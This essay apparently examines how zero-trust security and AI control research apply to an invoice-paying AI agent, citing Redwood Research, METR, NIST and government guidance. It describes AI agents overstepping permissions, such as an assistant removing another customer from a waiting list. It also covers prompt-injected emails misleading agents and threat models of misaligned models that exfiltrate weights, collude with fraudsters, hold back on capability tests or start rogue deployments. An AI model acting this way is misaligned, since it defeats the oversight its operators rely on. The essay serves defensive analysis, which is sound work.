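| What it logs | Access decisions, network traffic and the state of devices | Every meaningful action, with enough evidence to reproduce the outcome |
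| What happens on failure | The system refuses or ends the connection | An authorised person stops the model, and the company informs those affected |

### What carries over

Independent controls, least privilege and logging need little change from zero trust. A zero-trust policy engine already runs outside the program that makes a request. Least privilege is part of the definition of zero trust, and the engine already logs each decision. The invoice company can give its agent an identity in the system its clerks use and add the agent's permissions to the same policy.

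Rose and colleagues also consider how the control layer might fail, which Nadella does not. An administrator who can edit the policy can make a mistake or an unapproved change, so the company should log and audit every edit. If the policy administrator goes offline, nothing can connect and all work stops. The stored policy is also valuable to an attacker because it shows which accounts are worth stealing. The invoice agent has no reason to read any limits in it except perhaps its own.

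### When every check passes

Suppose a dishonest supplier sends a false invoice for 2,000 euros. The agent logs in with its own identity, from an approved computer and during working hours. It asks to pay a registered supplier an amount within its limit. The request breaks none of the policy engine's rules, so the engine approves it and the company loses the money.

Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still reach anything the account is allowed to access. They expect a system that tracks normal behaviour to catch some of these cases, but one extra payment on a day that usually has 40 is barely abnormal. They also warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent that manages security into doing something the attacker had no permission to do.

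*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of this problem at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare's staff had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write in that directory.

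The customer had no authority over the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it served two masters, the customer and Tymshare, and could not indicate whose authority it was using for each file. Tymshare tried letting programs choose between two sources of authority, but some programs soon needed more. The rules for opening a file eventually contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

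Hardy preferred capabilities, which work like keys that both identify a file and permit its use. The compiler would hold a key to the statistics file, and each customer would hand over a key to the file for the debugging notes. A customer without access to the billing file could not hand over a key to it.

The invoice agent is a deputy of the same kind, because a supplier cannot spend the company's money but can email an agent that can. The company could replace the agent's general power to pay with something like Hardy's keys. When an employee placed an order, the ordering system would create a token for one payment to the supplier, up to the agreed price. The payment service would refuse any request without a token, so the agent could not pay an invoice that had no corresponding order.

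However, the agent can still be persuaded to misuse its tokens. Hardy's compiler had fixed code that would use the right key for each file, but a model decides what to do partly from the text it reads. A supplier's email might therefore lead the agent to use a genuine token before the goods arrive.

### What access decisions leave out

Nadella's design includes tasks that an access decision cannot do, such as checking results, because requests that are harmless separately may be harmful together. For example, an agent might reasonably be allowed to read suppliers' bids for next year's contract and to email suppliers, but it could use those permissions to send one supplier a rival's price. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST discussion paper (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), raises the question of how a company should judge the sensitivity of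 data that an agent has combined. Defences such as Fides can block some of these leaks by tracking the information itself, which an identity check does not do.

Access control also does not cover model diversity. A policy engine treats 40 agents with 40 identities as 40 separate subjects, even if they all share one model and its faults.

Zero trust helps more with stopping an agent, because the policy administrator can pause or end a session. Pausing a session to require a new login stops a thief who has a clerk's password but not the clerk's phone, but a misled agent still has its genuine credentials and will pass the check every time. Ending one session may also leave others open and a payment half-finished.

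### The case that zero trust is enough

Some security specialists think companies mostly need to apply what they already know. NIST's *Back to the Future*, by two of the institute's identity specialists, argues that many of the security problems with agents are the same ones identity systems have had for decades. People run agents under their own accounts, lend them their passwords, and give them keys that never expire and far too much access. Remedies such as separate identities and short-lived credentials already exist.

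Recent incidents give this view a lot of support. OpenAI's test agents shared a login to a service that had much wider network access than they did. Yue's email agent could delete messages, although it only needed to suggest deletions. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, discussed a news report of an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Nobody had attacked the assistant, and its user had not approved the method. Yet a booking system that let customers change only their own entries would probably have protected the other customer.

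Access rules are becoming more precise too. A traditional access token may give an agent broad permission to make payments. *Back to the Future* describes a newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows much narrower permissions, such as one for a single payment of a stated amount. Another proposal, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the limits over when one agent passes work to another, so that authority shrinks at each step.

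Even so, the argument works only for the access part of the problem. Even a very narrow access rule can't establish that the goods on an invoice arrived. *Back to the Future* itself also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a flaw or find a forgotten password, and that frequent approval requests make people careless.

Accountants solved that problem long ago by matching each invoice to an order and a delivery record before paying it. The missing controls are therefore also old, but they come from bookkeeping rather than network security. The company would still have to build the parts its zero-trust programme lacks, even if all of this could be called "well-applied zero trust".

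### What governments now advise

The most detailed official advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), combines zero trust with controls on the agent's work. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with help from agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released it on 1 May. The advice recommends managing agents within existing security frameworks and cites NIST's zero-trust description. It also tightens that description for agents by recommending a central policy decision on every request.

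One of its examples shows why. A customer-support agent uses a scheduling tool from another company, and the system checks permissions only at startup. An attacker takes over the tool, and the agent keeps using the old permission decisions to reach functions that should require a new check. The attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Another example is a modern confused deputy. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The log looks normal because every action is recorded under the agent's identity.

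Several recommendations go beyond controlling access. Agents should not be able to write to logs, and a person should review any request to delete a log. Designers should decide which actions need human approval, instead of leaving that to the agent. People should be able to interrupt a task and, where possible, reverse it. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to have a way to halt agents.

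The agencies are more cautious than Nadella about which jobs an agent should have. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out an agent that pays 80,000 euros a day. In other respects they are more trusting. They suggest giving an agent more freedom as experience with it grows, and lowering its trust score when it behaves oddly, which makes sense if the main danger is error. Under Nadella's assumption, a good record should not be enough to raise an agent's payment limit, because a model with hidden aims could behave well until it had the access it needed to pursue them.

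The guidance also recommends having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. The company should not count these as independent approvals, since different models often make the same errors. Another recommendation is attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. This would reveal whether someone had altered the harness after the company approved it, but it would not expose a backdoor already in the approved model or help when an honest agent misreads an invoice.

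NIST has not yet settled how zero trust should apply to agents. In February, Booth and colleagues asked for views on this and on how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that they received more than 600 formal responses. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the NIST centre running the project, held a working session on zero trust for AI systems on 5 May, explaining that a draft had drawn many comments on agents and zero trust (NCCoE, 2026). By November, the project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of comments and invited more. Separately, NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents.

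Microsoft's December advice to governments likewise adds a brake to familiar zero-trust measures.

### What a company can reuse and what it must add

If the invoice company already runs zero trust, it can extend each part of the programme:

| Existing part | How to use it for the agent | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Give the agent its own identity and short-lived credentials | A record of the model behind each identity, so that staff can find every agent that shares a fault |
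| Policy engine | Check every payment request, not just the start of a session | The amount, the order and proof of delivery |
| Access log | Record each decision | The emails and files the agent read before its request |
| Device monitoring | Check that the harness is the approved version | Tests with false invoices, because approved software can still make mistakes |
| Session control | Cut the agent off from the payment service | A stop that reaches its other sessions and subagents, and rules for unfinished payments |

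The company should make the additions in the payment service first, because they limit losses no matter what misleads the agent. It can hold off on adding a second model until it knows which errors the ordinary checks miss.

A company that has planned a zero-trust programme but mostly not implemented it has more urgent work to do. Old passwords in shared folders and former employees' accounts may have gone unnoticed for years because no one had a reason to look for them. An agent that searches every available folder for a way to finish its task could find them on its first day of use.

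## How the design relates to AI control research

Zero trust developed as a defence against people who break into networks. AI control is a newer field that studies whether a company can use an AI system safely even if the model is working against the company's safeguards. Nadella doesn't mention the field in his essay, but his advice to assume that a model is compromised is close to its founding idea.

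### Control and alignment

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt set out that idea in 2024 in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. They argued that AI developers should have safety measures that prevent unacceptable outcomes even if a model is misaligned (has aims its developer did not intend) and deliberately tries to defeat those measures. Redwood Research writes in its *Reading List* that it often describes what control should prevent as a "rogue deployment". This is a model running outside the safeguards its developer intended.

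Alignment researchers try to give models the right aims in the first place. A simple formula shows how the two kinds of work fit together:

chance of serious harm = chance that the model has harmful aims × chance that it succeeds if it has them

Suppose a developer puts the first chance at 10% and the second at 20%. The chance of serious harm is then 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Alignment research aims to lower the first number and control research the second, and halving either one halves the risk. Nobody knows how to measure the first number well. According to Redwood Research's *AI Control*, verifying that models are trustworthy will become harder as they get better at strategic reasoning and at recognising tests. The group therefore thinks that limiting what an untrustworthy model could do will become more important.

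Nadella in effect sets the first number to 100%, which raises the chance of serious harm in the example to 20%. That is far too high if the harm is a catastrophe. But the invoice company can also limit the size of the harm. Even if its agent succeeds at everything its permissions allow, the company can lose no more than 100,000 euros a day through the agent's payments.

Redwood Research is concerned with harms that no daily limit would make tolerable. Redwood's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* lists the three its author considers most plausible. A model might copy its own weights out of the company, hack the data centres so thoroughly that the developer can't see what is happening inside them, or take control of the company by threatening or bribing its leaders. A single success could be enough to cause intolerable harm, so control researchers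 have to pay more attention to whether the safeguards would hold.

### Error, attack and intent

Control research concentrates on models that intentionally cause harm. Nadella's "compromised" also has to cover a model that misreads an invoice or follows a hidden instruction, and in an accounts department these failures are probably much more common than deliberate harm. A limit that contains a capable, hostile model will usually contain a careless one with the same permissions, because the hostile model could do deliberately anything the careless one might do by accident.

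However, a hostile model could do more harm to the invoice company with an outside partner than alone. The payment service pays only registered suppliers, so the agent has nowhere to send stolen money for its own use. A dishonest supplier has a registered account but can't submit payments. Together they could steal the company's money every day, so the company has to plan for them working together.

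Planning only for sabotage can also distract a company from small, frequent losses. If the agent pays the wrong supplier 2,000 euros once a week, the company loses 100,000 euros over 50 working weeks, minus whatever it recovers. Control researchers would not call that a catastrophe, but the company might never lose as much to a model with hidden aims.

### Rules, people and other models

Redwood's main research paper on control studied how weaker, trusted models could oversee stronger, untrusted ones. Nadella also recommends that models test one another, but he wants fixed rules and people to have the final authority. He has little choice, because he starts by assuming that every model is compromised, so none can be the trusted overseer. Redwood's approach depends on trusting some models more than others, a distinction Nadella does not make. One reason to trust a weaker model more is that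 it is less able to carry out a harmful plan and hide it.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of work in mind. Ordinary software can check whether a payment exceeds 10,000 euros, but no simple rule can establish whether 3,000 lines of new code contain a deliberate weakness, and people can't read all the code if agents produce that much every few minutes. A developer may then have to accept a model as overseer, despite the weaknesses testers have found in such monitors. The invoice company can rely on rules for payments and use the second model only for questions that rules can't answer.

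### How to tell whether containment holds

Nadella wants companies' tests to include attacks, but he doesn't say how capable the attacker should be or how much harm the attacker may do before the system fails the test. Control researchers try to be more exact. Redwood's standard depends on whether a model could defeat the safeguards, regardless of whether it would try to.

Researchers can test what a model is able to do by telling it to attack, instead of waiting to see whether it will. This helps with the problem of models that recognise tests. The result is still uncertain, because a model that held back would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

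The invoice company already plans to replace its agent with a hostile program in one of its tests. That test covers only the attacks its engineers thought of. To measure containment, the company would first have to make a claim that a test could disprove, such as this one:

*An attacker as capable as the current model, using the agent's credentials for a week, cannot pay out more than 100,000 euros in any 24 hours or pay an unregistered account.*

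The claim specifies the attacker's ability, the time available and the largest acceptable loss. It also has an expiry date, because a test against the current model provides little evidence about the next one.

Nadella's essay also doesn't cover when to take a model's access away altogether. Pistillo and colleagues recommended that the US government define the behaviour that would disqualify a model from sensitive work. Without such a definition, a company that already assumes its models are compromised would change nothing after proof that the agent had used a stolen password, since it had supposedly expected this all along. The invoice company could decide now to withdraw the model after any use of another person's credentials, until someone has found the cause.

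### The access that useful agents need

An agent with very little access can't do much work. A company that wants more from its agents will be tempted to give them the same access as its employees, and containment would then restrict them less.

Redwood's infrastructure essay examines how this might happen inside an AI developer, using a March 2027 scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress. The developer runs 200,000 copies of a model that programs better than any person and runs at 30 times human speed. In the more hopeful version, the copies have roughly the permissions of a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. They can submit jobs to the scheduler, the software that allocates computers, but can't change it. In the more worrying version, they also rewrite the scheduler, the operating system and the software that runs the network.

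Even in the hopeful version, a model with a researcher's permissions might be able to start an unauthorised copy of itself, or corrupt the data the developer will use to train later models, without violating any limit the infrastructure enforces. AISI's test had the same problem on a smaller scale, because the permissions already allowed the harm.

Several pressures could push a developer towards the worrying version:

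- New hardware needs new low-level software, and models could write it quickly.
- Models might make existing infrastructure run much faster.
- A developer that fears flaws or backdoors in outside software may want to replace it in a hurry.

Agents may also work more efficiently on one shared machine than on separate ones, but separation makes it easier to control what each agent can access. Shared hardware can leak information even when the permissions are correct. Redwood compares this to a shared bathroom, where people learn when their housemates shower. Fixed shower times would stop the leak, but the bathroom would sometimes be empty while someone waited to use it. The essay expresses uncertainty about how strong all these pressures will be.

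AI developers have already had trouble with agents' access to sensitive resources. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report Anthropic published in August 2026, includes a section on an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had such access.

Most companies, however, need agents for work that is much easier to confine:

| Agent's job | Access it needs | What fixed rules can control |
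|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices | One mailbox, the orders, the register and the payment service | Nearly every payment |
| Answering customers | Order records and a way to send replies | Which records it reads, but not whether a reply is right |
| Maintaining a website | The site's code and testing tools | Where it writes, but not what the code does |
| AI research | Large computing clusters, training data and sometimes model weights | Some limits on jobs, but little about whether the research is honest |
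| Building the cluster's infrastructure | The software that enforces permissions | Very little, because the agent can change the rules |

For jobs near the top of the table, the need for access is a weak objection. Narrow permissions may even suit agents better than people, because an agent can request a thousand customer records one at a time, which an employee would find tedious. Redwood's essay also mentions that AI workers could operate under detailed permissions with fairly little difficulty, which might improve security. Ordinary software has to handle the requests, though, because people who receive a thousand of them will stop reading them.

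The objection becomes more serious when an ordinary company lets an agent work on the control layer, which is a small version of the scenario that worries Redwood. Suppose the invoice company has a second agent that maintains its software and can edit the payment service. That agent could raise the 10,000-euro limit or remove the check against purchase orders, and the invoice agent's narrow permissions would no longer protect the company.

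The company can avoid this by keeping the payment service in a separate repository that the second agent can read but not change. A person has to read and install any change the agent proposes. This is practical as long as the service stays small, which is another reason to follow Anderson's advice from 1972. The agent can still have broad access to the website, where mistakes do less harm.

### Low risk because of limited ability

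*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, although it said the evidence could still support a rating of very low. The newer, 186-page report also covers automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains.

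METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026, ten days after Nadella's essay. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

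METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of rogue deployments inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), which summarizes the report, METR found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust. METR's report did not cover indirect ways in which AI might undermine human control. The break-in at Hugging Face happened a few months later.

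If the risk is low mainly because models are not capable enough, it can rise as they become more capable, even if their aims stay the same. In the earlier example, if a more capable model got past the same safeguards 80% of the time instead of 20%, the chance of serious harm would rise from 2% to 8%. METR's review therefore supports Nadella's view that a provider's assurances are not enough, but it doesn't show that his design would do better.

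The review offers the invoice company little reassurance, because a model needs far less ability to pay a false invoice than to cause a catastrophe. As models improve, some of the company's controls will stay effective longer than others. A more capable agent still can't use an argument to get a payment of 12,000 past the payment service's limit of 10,000. But it may be better at finding a programming mistake in the service, a password in an old email or an argument that convinces a manager to approve a payment. The company can keep its rules when it changes models, but it has to retest the software and retrain the people that enforce them.

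### Whether containment buys enough time

Shlegeris and Greenblatt thought developers could meet their control standard for "early transformatively useful AIs" without a fundamental research breakthrough, and that this would substantially reduce the risk from models that try to subvert their safeguards. They did not promise that the same measures would work for every later system.

On this view, containment gives researchers more time to work on alignment. Companies can get useful work from models that nobody can vouch for, and some of that work can go into alignment research. Someone then has to find a way to align more capable models before the safeguards can no longer contain them. According to Tom Reed's summary of an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview recorded in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution, expected that superintelligence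 could arrive within two to three years. He thought AI companies' alignment plans might work, but saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working as systems went from human-level to superhuman.

The time is useful only if people spend it on alignment. Containment could instead slow that work if it makes models seem safe enough to sell and reduces the pressure to understand them. Nadella mentions alignment only to set it aside. That is reasonable for the invoice company, which can't retrain its model, but Microsoft also develops models and can't leave the problem to its suppliers.

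Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI and was among those who responded to Nadella's post, puts more weight on alignment. He was already interested in containment in 2023, when he ran the start-up Inflection AI. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he defined it as always being able to slow a technology down or even stop it completely. He also wanted governments to license powerful AI systems, as Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported. Containing a whole technology is a much larger undertaking than Nadella's proposal, because a company can block its own agent's payments but has no such control over the thousands of others using the technology.

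Suleyman has since argued that safety and containment should come before pursuing full alignment, according to LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Warns Industry Against Rushing AI Development*. But in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he wrote that people would have to both contain and align a self-improving superintelligence "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". He said every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part.

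At the end of November 2026, Suleyman went further and said that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line on how much control AI should have* (2026). Nadella, by contrast, explains how to use a model that may be misaligned. The two positions are compatible if Suleyman's rule is for companies that build models and Nadella's is for companies that use them. Microsoft does both, so it would have to follow both rules. Suleyman's rule also requires a reliable way to tell whether a model is aligned, and METR's review suggests that Anthropic, at least, did not yet have one.

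### Containing a much smarter system

Some supporters of containment doubt that it would work on a system far more intelligent than the people controlling it. Suleyman said superintelligent AI would be very difficult to contain or align with human values, according to The Hans India's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman Warns AI Superintelligence Could Slip Beyond Human Control*. He called pursuing it an "anti-goal", something the industry should avoid. In his own essay, he wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to the problem.

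Redwood's infrastructure essay gives one reason for doubt. Amazon's cloud service has good security, but the author thinks it would probably not withstand vastly superintelligent AIs that put hundreds of thousands of years of human work into hacking it. In the essay's scenario, 200,000 copies each work 30 times as fast as a person, so together they do the work of 6 million programmers, or 500,000 years of work in one month. Copies of one model may repeat each other's ideas, which would make the real advantage smaller, but human defenders could still hardly match it.

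People are another weak point. A system that gives advice is useful only if people act on it, and through them it can affect the world even without internet access or the ability to make payments. A much smarter system might give advice whose consequences its users can't foresee, and approval from someone who doesn't understand a plan provides little protection.

However, even a very intelligent model can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. A small payment service with no programming mistakes would refuse any model's request for an oversized payment. Developers could also use more capable models to find and fix flaws, so defences would improve along with attacks. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether people can keep the critical parts of a system small enough to get right, and whether they can limit what they do on the system's advice. Both seem feasible for paying invoices, but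 much less so for an AI developer whose models redesign its data centres.

Nadella wrote that more advanced models will need more advanced containment, but gave no reason to think that containment can keep up. His title may suggest a broader claim than his argument supports, since the success of controls on today's agents is not evidence that similar controls would contain a system far beyond human ability. Another option is to limit how far AI surpasses human intelligence, which The News International reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had proposed.

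The invoice company can limit the gap on its own side by continuing to use a modest, thoroughly tested model, since matching invoices to orders doesn't require a superintelligence. This would also fit Nadella's December advice to send routine work to smaller models. But the company can't control which model a fraudster uses to write invoices.
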